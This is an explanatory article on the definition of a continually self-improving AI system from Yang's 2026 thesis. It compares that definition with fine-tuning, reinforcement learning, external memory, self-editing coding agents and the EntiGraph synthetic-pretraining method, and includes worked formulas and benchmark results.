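# What counts as a continually self-improving AI system

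## The definition and the words it uses

A continually self-improving AI system is, roughly, one that keeps improving after its makers have finished building it, through its own work rather than theirs. The exact definition comes from *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford doctoral thesis in statistics from March 2026. The thesis sets out two assumptions and three properties that a system must satisfy, then reports experiments toward each property in turn.

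Yang starts from three ways people limit current AI systems. A model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, don't change after training ends. The supply of human writing to train on is finite. The training algorithms are only those that human researchers have thought of and tried.

In the slides for the thesis defense on March 3, Yang (2026) criticized models for having "static weights after human creation". In the thesis abstract, Yang makes the milder and more accurate claim that developers can update a model's weights after training, but that the model learns very little from a small, specialized body of text. A model learns linear algebra from textbooks, lecture notes, forum threads and code that all cover the same material, but a new codebase doesn't have many texts explaining it.

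In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They forecast that language models would use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032 if trends held, or earlier if developers trained models on unusually large amounts of text for their size. The definition depends on the stock running out, but not on the date.

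### How a model gets its weights

A neural network is a web of small computing units. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its own weights and passes on one result. What the network can do depends on the values of those weights. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses "parameters" for the weights together with other numbers called biases, but in practice "parameters" and "weights" are nearly interchangeable. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters.

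A language model is a neural network that, given a stretch of text, assigns a probability to each token that could come next. In the textbook's example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "So long and thanks for". In pretraining, the model makes such predictions throughout an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. At every position, the training program computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. If that token is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If the model had given "all" a probability of 0.9, the loss would have been about 0.11. The program then changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, a procedure called gradient descent. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token. A model that becomes good at prediction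 learns much besides grammar, since completing a sentence like "The square root of 4 is" takes some arithmetic.

The text does need structure. A thought experiment in Yang's slides describes a world with only five tokens, A to E, where every document is a random string of these tokens. A model could train on such documents forever and learn nothing useful, since no token carries any information about the next.

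Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. For a test text of n tokens, w₁ to wₙ, it is the inverse of the probability that the model assigns to the whole text, with an n-th root so that long and short texts are comparable:

perplexity = (1 / P(w₁ … wₙ))^(1/n)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better. Jurafsky and Martin caution that perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so it compares models fairly only when they split text the same way.

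Fine-tuning changes a pretrained model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of data. It is usually called continued pretraining when the model keeps training on next-token prediction, as though the new text had come at the end of the pretraining data. The models that people talk to have gone through several more rounds of training, which also change the weights: first on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has picked the better one, and then on problems whose answers a program can check.

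Whatever a model picks up from a user's prompt sits in its context, the text it is currently processing, and as Jurafsky and Martin point out, it vanishes when the conversation ends. It can also be lost sooner. One of Yang's slides shows a chat in which software has compressed the early turns to save room, so that by turn 100 the model can no longer tell what came up in turn 20.

Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes it as a common and legitimate method that labs use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. For Yang's purposes it is a kind of cheating, because a weak model can nearly always improve by copying a strong one, and the improvement then comes from the strong model.

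### The formula, the assumptions and the properties

The definition rests on one line, which describes how a system comes into being:

`ai_system = learning_algorithm(training_signal)`

It reads like a function in a program, with a training signal as the input to a learning algorithm and an AI system as the output. For a language model, the training signal is human knowledge in the form of internet text, and the AI system is the resulting model. The learning algorithm includes the architecture (the design of the network, nearly always the Transformer at present), the next-token objective, and the optimizer, which is the rule that adjusts the weights. Yang uses "learning algorithm" broadly, since many people would take it to mean the optimizer alone.

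With the formula in hand, the assumptions and properties are short.

- **A1.** The system consists of one or more neural networks, so that its knowledge lies in a well-defined set of weights.
- **A2.** A pretraining phase that consumed a great deal of resources created the system, in the way the formula describes.
- **P1.** After pretraining, the system goes on acquiring new knowledge into its weights "without catastrophically forgetting existing capabilities".
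- **P2.** The training signal comes from the system itself, and training on it "yields continued improvement beyond what existing human-generated signals provide".
- **P3.** It is the system that "autonomously determines" which learning algorithm to apply to its training signals.

Catastrophic forgetting, in P1, is the loss of existing abilities when a network trains on something new.

The assumptions give the properties a clear meaning. P1 depends on A1 because a system with no weights has nowhere to put new knowledge. A2 makes it clear when the system was created. "After its creation" is vague for a program that developers have patched every week since its first version, but if a system came out of one long and expensive training run, everything later than the run counts as after. The formula also separates the model, the data and the algorithm as three things that could improve, and the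 three properties correspond to them fairly closely.

The assumptions mention transformers and internet text only as examples. A state space model, which is a different network design, would also qualify, as would a system that learned from images or used an optimizer other than gradient descent. Under the formula, improvement has to come from learning on a signal. A faster chip does not count, because it only makes the same model answer sooner. Editing the weights by hand, which Yang calls "manual weight surgery", does not count either.

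The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) treats an agent at any moment as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights of the underlying model and Σ is the scaffold, meaning the prompts, code, tools and stored notes around the model. It defines self-improvement as any lasting change to either part caused by the agent's own activity. An agent that rewrites its prompts and keeps the better version has improved itself by this definition, but has made no progress on P1 by Yang's, because its weights haven't changed.

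None of the properties has a threshold, so P1 does not specify how much forgetting is catastrophic or how much new knowledge is enough. P1 also lacks the word "autonomously", so it would still hold if a person chose the documents, handed them over and started the training.

The definition also leaves unclear what counts as the same system over time. P1 describes one set of weights that keeps gaining knowledge. But a system that used P3 to pick a new architecture would normally have to train a new network from scratch, and Yang's main experiment on P2 likewise uses one model's output to pretrain another. "Itself" must therefore include a successor, or much of the work in the thesis would not meet the thesis's own definition.

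The properties also don't cover who decides what counts as better. Yang expects people to keep deciding this, and the last chapter of the thesis describes a researcher who no longer proposes the ideas but still specifies the objectives. So "autonomously" in P3 applies only to how the system learns, while someone else sets its goals.

### Two wordings

The defense slides and the thesis date from the same month and give the same five conditions, but some of the differences in wording matter.

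| | Thesis | Defense slides |
|---|---|---|
| A2, on the pretraining signal | "is human knowledge" | "encompasses much of human knowledge" |
| P2 | "continued improvement beyond what existing human-generated signals provide" | "improvement beyond what human-generated signals provide" |
| P3 | "autonomously determines" | "can autonomously design" |

The change in A2 is the least important. "Much of human knowledge" would exclude a network pretrained on one narrow subject, while the thesis wording allows it. Neither version clearly covers a program that learned a board game purely by playing against itself, since its training used hardly any human knowledge.

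The slides' version of P2 omits two words that are in the thesis, "continued" and "existing". Omitting "continued" makes P2 looser, because a system passes if it trains once on its own output, gets better, and gains nothing from doing so again. The thesis excludes that system, although it does not specify how many rounds of gain would be enough. Omitting "existing" makes P2 stricter. Read literally, the slides require self-generated data to beat human data in general, including text that nobody has written yet, whereas the thesis only requires it to add something to what people have already written.

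In Yang's own pretraining experiment, self-generated text did better than repeating a fixed stock of human documents, but not as well as an unlimited supply of fresh ones. If the fixed stock stands in for all the human text there is, this result meets the standard set by the word "existing" but not the slide's standard.

The two versions of P3 differ in whether the system must use an ability or only have it, and in whether it must invent a learning algorithm or only choose one. A system that picks among three optimizers written by people, with no one overruling its pick, determines its learning algorithm without designing anything, so it meets the thesis version but not the slides version. A system that can invent a better optimizer, but whose operators decide what actually runs, meets only the slides version, which requires just the ability. Yang does not seem to consider the distinction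 important, because the thesis's last chapter returns to "design" when it describes what the experiment on P3 achieved. Still, anyone checking whether a system meets P3 has to pick one version. Tuning a learning rate (the size of the steps that an optimizer takes), for example, could meet the thesis version but hardly counts as design.

### The comparison with people

Yang also defines such a system in one sentence, as one that, once created, keeps working on itself without outside direction and can "improve itself better than its human creators can improve it". In the last chapter, Yang identifies "can improve it" as the key phrase. The system has to be better than people at improving AI, but it does not have to be stronger than them in general.

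This summarizes P1 to P3 but also adds a comparison with human engineers. P2 makes a comparison only with human data. P3 requires the system to choose its own learning algorithm, but does not require that algorithm to be good by human standards.

So a system can satisfy one version of the definition and not the other. A system might study new documents every night, write itself useful exercises, pick its own optimizer and improve a little each week, while the engineers who built it could have produced the same gain in an afternoon. It would satisfy P1 to P3 but not the sentence. Conversely, a system might run its own training better than any human team could, but do so by finding the best human-written text and learning from that. It would fail P2 because it produces none of its own training signal, but it may well satisfy the sentence.

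The thesis does not settle which version takes precedence when they conflict. The formal statement is labeled "Definition 1", but the closing chapter uses the sentence to judge the experiments. The sentence is also harder to apply, since it does not specify who counts as a creator or how much time and computing power each side gets.

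## How it differs from fine-tuning, external memory and agents that rewrite their own code

Models commonly improve after pretraining, because developers change their weights many times before the public uses them. Under Yang's definition, whether a system counts as continually self-improving depends on how much of that work it does itself and whether the result ends up in its weights.

### Post-training step by step

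Supervised fine-tuning, the first round of post-training, trains the model on instructions paired with good responses, using the same next-token loss as pretraining. The next round is learning from human preferences. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of the model's responses people prefer. Reinforcement learning (RL) then adjusts the language model so that the reward model scores its responses higher. In RL generally, a model makes attempts, something scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely.

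The training round on checkable problems needs no reward model, because the verifier (whatever checks the output) can be a program that compares answers or runs tests on code. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as one reason RL became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Finally, developers retrain on a schedule, either by continuing pretraining on newer text or by training a successor.

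| Step | Who supplies the signal | Who chose the algorithm | Who decides when to update | Properties met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | People or another model | Developers | Developers | P1 at most in part |
| Learning from preferences | The model writes responses, people judge them | Developers | Developers | P2 in part |
| RL on checkable tasks | Developers supply tasks and a verifier, the model writes attempts | Developers | Developers | P2 in part, P1 disputed |
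| Scheduled retraining | Mostly people, through newer text | Developers | Developers | P1, if old abilities survive |

No step meets P3, since developers choose the algorithm every time. The two steps that use RL partly meet P2. The model trains on its own attempts, some of which may be better than anything people have written about the problem, but people still supply the problems and the standard for judging the attempts.

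Scheduled retraining comes closest to P1. P1 doesn't require the system to start its own training, so a model that a company updates every month with recent news would meet it, provided the model keeps its old abilities. Some training methods make this harder than others. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compares RL with supervised fine-tuning and reports that RL disturbed general ability least, while supervised fine-tuning typically lowered it.

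### What 1,000 examples can bring out

Fine-tuning can raise a model's scores a great deal while giving it very little new information. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that Yang co-led and later included in the thesis. The researchers collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning and an answer for each. They cut this pool to 1,000, keeping mostly questions that neither of two Qwen models could answer. The selection covered 50 subject areas and favored long reasoning. Fine-tuning the larger Qwen model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on these 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

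| Test | Before | After fine-tuning | With budget forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 competition math problems) | 26.7% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| MATH500 (500 competition math problems) | 84.0% | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (198 PhD-level science questions) | 49.0% | 56.6% | 59.6% |

On AIME the model went from 8 correct answers to 15. Budget forcing, in the last column, is a trick at answering time that leaves the weights alone. When the model tries to stop reasoning, the software blocks it and adds the word "Wait", and the model often goes on to find its own mistake. (The thesis prints 59.6% for GPQA Diamond next to the other two scores without budget forcing, but in the original paper that figure belongs to the run with it.)

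An automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the training answers as correct. Muennighoff and colleagues deliberately kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning. Training on all 59,000 examples instead of 1,000 gave no substantial further gain. A model seems unlikely to have learned much mathematics from 1,000 problems with nearly half the answers wrong. Yang concludes that the ability was already in the pretrained weights, and that fine-tuning taught the model to express it as an explicit chain of thought.

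Yang draws a much larger conclusion from this, that pretraining sets the ceiling for everything that comes later. If a model did not gain an ability in pretraining, Yang argues, later training cannot "elicit" it. This is true by definition if "elicit" means bringing out what is already there. But Yang's conclusion also requires that post-training does nothing else, and s1 is weak evidence for that. s1 started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already been through some post-training, so some of its hidden ability could have come from there. A similar model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 examples reached 72.6% on AIME, so either 1,000 examples didn't bring out everything or the larger set added something new. Whether or not Yang is right about the ceiling, s1 would fail P2 because it used a stronger model's reasoning.

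### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

RL is the better test of Yang's claim, because the model learns from its own attempts and has no teacher to copy. Researchers have mostly argued about it in terms of pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

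A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will almost always fail on a single attempt, but it has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. If RL only makes existing solutions more frequent, it should raise pass@1 and leave pass@256 about the same.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found roughly this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models (the models before RL) caught up and usually overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a math benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. When the researchers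 read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, they found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of them.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller experiment. After a short run of RL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 29 grade-school problems it had been getting wrong, but the original model could also solve all 29 within 64 attempts.

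The arithmetic of a common RL method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), helps explain the pattern. For each problem the model writes a group of attempts, and the verifier gives each one a reward r of 1 or 0. Training then pushes each attempt up or down in proportion to its advantage:

advantage = (r − r̄) / (σ + ε)

Here r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If 2 of 8 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all 8 fail, as happens on problems just beyond the model's ability, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the reward provides no training signal.

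Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around this. They found problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, had a teacher model write solutions to a small number of them, fine-tuned the model on those solutions, and then ran GRPO. Across five models, ordinary RL lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while their method raised it by 9.8. That gain came only after a teacher had supplied the missing signal, and P2 requires the signal to come from the system itself. Yue and colleagues likewise found that distillation could give a model new reasoning patterns where RL could not. Their finding is hard to reconcile with Yang's use of s1, itself a distillation experiment, as evidence that post-training only brings out abilities the model already had.

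RL without a teacher has also taken models beyond the abilities of their base model, at least in controlled settings. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model from scratch on an artificial language of symbol-rewriting rules, so they knew exactly what it had seen. One rule might let the model replace "dff" with "b". The task was to shrink a long string to a single target symbol within 256 tokens. Applying one rule at a time took too many tokens for the harder strings, so the model could solve them only by finding shortcuts. Its only feedback was whether the final symbol was right.

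The pretrained model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, it solved problems at those levels within 16 attempts. Every legal rule was known, so the researchers could check each step, and they found that the model had merged rules into valid new ones. For example, it had combined "ae becomes c" and "bc becomes a" into "bae becomes a". They repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. Before RL, it rarely solved the circuits that needed shortcuts, even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four rising levels of difficulty, within 16 attempts. In 7 of 9 test circuits, it also correctly applied a shortcut that training had never required.

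These results conflict less than they seem to. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds that RL adds ability only when the task had light coverage in pretraining and the practice problems are at the edge of what the model can do. Yue and colleagues tested mostly on school mathematics and common coding problems, which pretraining covers heavily. Artificial puzzles often meet both conditions, and *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes one family of puzzles that a model solved completely after RL in stages.

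Pretraining still matters a great deal on this account. In the rewriting experiment, RL found shortcuts only if pretraining had shown the model rules applied one after another toward a shorter string; seeing the same rules equally often but scattered did not work. Developers now prepare models for RL with mid-training, a late phase of next-token training on selected mathematics, science and code, typically 100 to 500 billion tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites a case in which the same GRPO recipe greatly improved a Qwen model but failed entirely on a Llama model, because only the Qwen model had already learned habits such as checking its own work. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests choosing mid-training data for the skills that RL can later combine, even if those data don't give the best scores before RL.

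"Ceiling" is too strong a word, because RL can combine what a model learned in pretraining to produce things that the pretrained model would practically never have produced. We can't say strictly never, because a language model gives almost any string some tiny probability, so it would eventually produce the right answer given enough attempts. All of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't show how far much longer RL runs on much larger models can go. The controlled experiments are still encouraging for P1 and P2, because a model's own attempts can be a source of new ability that goes into the weights.

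### Notes, retrieval and long context

A model can also use information that never enters its weights. A user can paste a whole manual into the prompt if the model's context is long enough. With retrieval, software searches a collection of documents and puts the most relevant passages into the context. An agent can write notes to a file and read them in a later session. None of these methods changes the weights, so none meets P1.

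There is a good case for counting external memory as continual self-improvement. Suppose a client tells an assistant on Monday that her company has moved, and on Tuesday the assistant sends an invoice to the new address. The client can't tell whether the assistant stored the address in its weights or in a file, and has no reason to care. The assistant's maintainers have reason to prefer a file, since they can read it and correct or delete any line that turns out to be wrong. Researchers can edit single facts in a model's weights, but as Yang points out, the method doesn't scale to a whole body of knowledge.

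Yang gives two reasons for preferring weights to retrieval. Retrieval keeps knowledge outside the model, and the size of the context limits retrieval. The first reason only restates the difference between the two methods. In A1, Yang also argues that a system without weights would have nowhere to write new knowledge, but it could write that knowledge to a file.

The limit on context is a better reason to train knowledge into the weights instead of keeping it in notes. A note helps only if the software finds it at the right moment and has room for it, while the weights affect every prediction, including those where nobody would have thought to search. Similarly, a doctor who has studied a rare disease may recognize it in a patient who came in about something else, without first having to suspect it and look it up in a textbook. This matters much more for a new branch of mathematics than for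 an address.

The two approaches also work together. In Yang's experiments on the QuALITY books, retrieval still helped a model that had already been trained on the same text. Developers can also later train a model on its accumulated notes, which puts the knowledge in them into the weights, so P1 then applies.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

Some agents keep much more than notes outside the weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a coding agent that edits its own program. It is named after a theoretical machine that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial, but it tests each change instead. Its language model stays fixed while the agent edits the scaffold, the Python code that determines which tools the model has, what it reads and how it goes about a task.

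The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system then went through 80 rounds:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads logs of its own test results, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent tries 10 coding tasks, and more if it does well.
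4. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The fourth rule lets the search recover from bad patches. Two ancestors of the best agent scored below their own parents. On SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, and on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves finer editing tools and began making several attempts and having a model choose the best. Two restricted versions did worse. One always used the original agent to write the changes, and its gains soon tapered off. The other kept no archive and could build only on its latest working version. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

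The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change one part of itself, the handwritten procedure that turned test results into instructions for the next edit. Getting better at coding also made the system better at editing itself, but an agent that judges research papers, for example, would not get this benefit from improving at its job. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a single, fully editable program containing a task agent, which does the job, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself.

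On Polyglot, this did about as well as the older system, improving from 8.4% to 26.7%. It also worked outside coding. The agents learned to predict whether conferences had accepted a paper, reaching a median accuracy of 71% on unseen papers, against 63% for an existing human-designed agent. They started at zero only because the first agent didn't give its answers in the required format. Their score for writing reward functions, the scoring rules used to train a simulated robot, rose from 0.060 to 0.372. When the researchers adapted the older system to these two tasks by hand, the remaining differences between the systems were not statistically significant.

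Zhang and colleagues took meta agents that had developed on paper review and robotics, froze them, and gave them 50 rounds to build an agent that grades solutions to Olympiad math problems. The original meta agent achieved a median gain of zero, and the experienced ones achieved 0.630. Moving only the meta agent to math grading gave 0.620, and moving only the task agent gave 0.100. So the systems mostly carried over skill at making improvements. Some of the gain must again have come from getting the answer format right, though the original meta agent mostly failed to do even that.

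The experienced meta agents had built a log of scores and a memory. One entry recorded that generation 55 was the most accurate at paper review but too harsh, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine the two. Experience helped less when every system could keep rewriting itself. After 200 rounds, agents that started from experienced ones scored 0.640 and those that started from scratch scored 0.610, which was not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown improvement that speeds itself up.

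### Whether the gains carry over to new tasks

An agent that rewrites itself to do well on a set of tasks may only have fitted itself to those tasks. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SelfImprove-Bench*, tested for this with six games (this Yang is Jie Yang, not the author of the thesis). They kept the underlying model fixed and compared three methods. ACE keeps a growing playbook of advice, AHE revises its prompts, tools and code, and the third method was Hyperagents. Each of the three practiced on each game, which gives 18 pairs of method and game. The researchers then measured how much of the distance to a reference score an agent had covered:

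gain = (score after − score before) / (reference score − score before)

Counting the pairs with a positive gain in their results shows how the improvement thins out as the test moves away from practice.

| Test after practice | Pairs that improved |
|---|---|
| The same instances again | 10 of 18 |
| New instances at the same difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| Harder instances of the same game | 14 of 18 |
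| A different game that needs the same main ability | 9 of 18 |
| A game that needs a different main ability (Hyperagents only) | 5 of 8 |

The first row compares an agent's later performance on an instance with its first try, and performance got worse in 8 of 18 pairs. Catastrophic forgetting happens in a model's weights, but evidently an agent can also make its own notes and code worse. Transfer between games was erratic. All three methods improved at Sweepmine after practicing on Hero but got slightly worse at Hero after practicing on Sweepmine. Hyperagents did better at Farm after practicing on Combat than after practicing on Farm itself.

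Xu and colleagues also sorted the 915 changes that the agents had kept by the end. About 88% were to prompts and memory and 12% to the surrounding code. None were to the improver, the part that makes the improvements, although Hyperagents had permission to change it. In a follow-up on one game, they explicitly allowed the system to rewrite its improver, and between 20% and 45% of the changes it kept were to the improver. With one of the models tested, the system scored 1.326 this way and 1.207 with the improver held fixed.

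### Why A1 and P1 leave these agents out

Whether a self-editing agent meets P1 depends first on what counts as "the system". If the system is the language model alone, P1 fails because the model hasn't changed. If it is the model together with its code, the system has learned something, but A1 no longer holds, because A1 requires the system's knowledge to be in the weights and what it learned is in the code.

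In an experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues took the best agent, which had been developed using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and replaced that model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the newer model, the original code solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved code solved 59.5%. The improvement carried over to the newer model because it was in the agent's code rather than the older model's weights.

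The agents don't meet P2 either. They produce many logs, diagnoses and plans that could serve as a training signal, but no model trains on them, and the tasks come from benchmarks that people wrote. Hyperagents comes closest to P3 because it rewrites its own improvement procedure. But that procedure edits a program, whereas a learning algorithm in Yang's formula turns a signal into a model. People also fixed the rules for choosing parents and scoring offspring in the main experiments.

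If the definition covered "weights or code" instead of only "weights", the Darwin Gödel Machine would arguably satisfy P1, and Hyperagents would arguably satisfy part of P3. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* includes both under its broader definition, which counts any lasting change that an agent's own activity causes. Self-improvement through code has practical advantages because people can read every change and return to an earlier version in the archive. But the underlying model limits what the code around it can achieve, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They left out updates to the model because of the cost and complexity, but suggest that a future version could rewrite its own training script and make them. Such an agent would fall within Yang's definition, and P1 to P3 would then apply to it as written.

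## Writing new knowledge into the weights

P1 requires new knowledge in the weights, and the obvious way to add it is to continue pretraining on text that contains it. This works for broad fields such as law, medicine, mathematics and code, where the projects Yang lists for comparison each used about 15 billion to 620 billion tokens. A company's internal documents, or the few textbooks on a new branch of mathematics, may total only a million tokens, and plain continued pretraining mostly fails with so little text.

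### Why a small text teaches so little

Next-token training on a sentence makes a model better at predicting those words in that order. Suppose a story says once that the captain of the Orion is Mara Voss. A model trained on the story may learn to complete "The captain of the Orion is" with the right name but still be unable to say who Mara Voss is, because nothing in training required it to get from the name to the ship. Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse in 2023. A model that learns "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". Text about a well-known subject usually covers both directions and many other phrasings, but a single document usually doesn't. Yang also cites a finding by Allen-Zhu and Li that a model can need thousands of examples of one fact to learn it reliably.

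Training on the same passage repeatedly doesn't make up for this. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B on questions about short Wikipedia passages without showing it the passages. It answered 32.7% correctly before training, 33.5% after training on the relevant passage, and 32.2% after training on 200 passages together. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) describes the usual result of training on raw documents as shallow memorization, which leaves the model unable to recall the facts or reason with them.

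### Editing single facts

Knowledge editing changes a model's answers about specific facts without training it on text. Some editing methods find the weights that matter most for recalling one fact, then calculate a small change to them that makes the model give a new answer. Others leave the model's weights unchanged and store the corrected facts in a separate module. Either way, the input is usually a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Orion, captain, Mara Voss).

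Editing individual facts works when a company replaces its chief executive, but it is a poor way to teach a model a book. Someone would first have to break the book into thousands of triples, and much of what a reader learns, such as why a character lied, doesn't fit into a triple. The facts also depend on each other. If the Orion gets a new captain, the answer to "Who does the first officer report to?" has to change too, and editing the first fact doesn't guarantee that. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats learning from a body of documents as a different problem, in which the model has to use many related facts that the text expresses in different ways.

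### How EntiGraph expands a text

Yang's approach is to have a language model turn the small text into a much larger and more varied one, and then to continue pretraining on the result. The procedure, EntiGraph, comes from *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), which Yang wrote with four colleagues. It has three steps:

1. A language model reads a document and lists its important entities, which can be people, places, objects or ideas. For a linear algebra textbook, the list might include "linear space", "vector" and "SVD" (a way of factoring a matrix).
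2. For each pair of entities, the model receives the document again and writes about how the two relate in it. It does the same for some of the possible triplets.
3. The model that is supposed to learn the material continues pretraining on everything written in step 2.

The variety comes from the second step, because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of entities. A document with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 triplets. A model that writes about 435 different pairs has to approach the document from a new angle each time, whereas 435 rephrasings of it would be much alike.

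### The test on QuALITY

Yang tested EntiGraph on the 265 articles and short books in QuALITY, a reading comprehension benchmark. They are mostly science fiction and journalism, and average about 5,000 tokens each, or 1.3 million altogether. GPT-4 Turbo expanded them into 455 million tokens of new text. Yang then trained Llama 3 8B on two passes through this text, which took about 41 hours on eight H100 chips. Roughly one batch in ten came from ordinary pretraining text to limit forgetting.

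The test had 4,609 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Yang added the article's title and author to every question, since the model couldn't see the article and a question like "What does the author think?" doesn't identify it.

| Model | Text available when answering | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 39.49% |
| Llama 3 8B after EntiGraph training | None | 56.22% |
| Llama 3 8B | Retrieved passages | 60.35% |
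| Llama 3 8B after EntiGraph training | Retrieved passages | 62.60% |
| GPT-4 | None | 51.30% |
| GPT-4 | The whole article | 86.09% |

Training raised the model's score by 16.73 points and retrieval raised it by 20.86, so training achieved 80% of retrieval's gain. This was a hard comparison for training, because the retrieval software found the right article for 99.63% of the questions. Even when given the right passages, Llama 3 8B missed about 40% of the questions, whereas GPT-4 missed 14% when given the whole article. Many of the smaller model's mistakes must therefore come from weak reading rather than missing knowledge, and no method of storing the books would fix those.

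Accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the quantity of synthetic text doubled, up to 455 million tokens. Training on the original articles made the model slightly worse. Yang suggests that the articles state each fact in too few ways, and that they are such a narrow sample of English that training heavily on them damages general ability.

Paraphrasing helped, but much less than EntiGraph. Yang had a model repeatedly rewrite the articles using three different prompts, and stopped at 38 million tokens because accuracy was rising so slowly. About 21% of the two-token sequences in the paraphrases also appeared in the original article, compared with 23% for EntiGraph. The paraphrases therefore differed from the source in wording about as much as EntiGraph's text did, but they probably lacked new connections between the facts.

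The model could also use the knowledge beyond multiple-choice questions. After instruction tuning, the EntiGraph model drew on one of the articles to answer a question about how American dentistry had changed, although the question didn't mention the article. When asked for longer summaries of articles it couldn't see, it mostly added true and important points, whereas a model trained on the raw articles mostly added false ones. In a smaller test on 15 lecture transcripts from the online course provider Coursera, EntiGraph raised accuracy on exam questions from 48.26% to 53.87%.

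### Why rearranging text helps

A model learns much more from EntiGraph's text than from the source, even though the text only discusses what is already in the source. Yang's explanation is that a book may relate A to B in one chapter and B to C in another without ever relating A to C. A model trained on the book can memorize both stated relations and still not know how A relates to C, which EntiGraph's text states explicitly.

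Yang makes this precise with a toy model. There are V entities, and for each ordered pair (x, y), the source states how x relates to y with probability p. The language model knows exactly the relations it has trained on and infers nothing from them. EntiGraph then works in rounds:

1. It picks an ordered pair (x, y) at random.
2. It looks for the shortest chain of stated relations that leads from x to y.
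3. If there is a chain, it writes down how x relates to every entity along it, including y, and the model memorizes all of these relations.

Accuracy is the share of all ordered pairs whose relation the model knows.

Take 100 entities and p = 0.03. There are 9,900 ordered pairs, and the source states about 297 of them, or 3%. The average number of relations leading out of an entity, λ = pV, is 3. Following them outward from x leads to about 3 entities, then 9, then 27, and soon to most of the others. The search fails only if it dies out early, for example because x has no outgoing relations. The probability ρ that it dies out is the smallest solution of

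ρ = e^(λ(ρ − 1))

For λ = 3, this gives ρ ≈ 0.06. To connect x to y, the search outward from x has to survive, and so does a search backward from y. The share of pairs with a connecting chain is therefore about

C = (1 − ρ)² ≈ 0.94² ≈ 0.88

So about 88% of the relations become learnable from a text that states only 3% of them. The result depends heavily on how connected the text is. If λ is 1.5 instead of 3, only about 34% become learnable, and if λ is 1 or less, almost none do. By this reasoning, EntiGraph should work well on a novel or a textbook and poorly on a telephone directory.

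Yang also proves limits on how fast the model can learn. For a large number of entities, and leaving out a small error term, accuracy after t rounds lies between

p + C(1 − (1 − 1/(V(V − 1)))^t)

and

p + C(1 − (1 − log V / (V(V − 1) log λ))^t)

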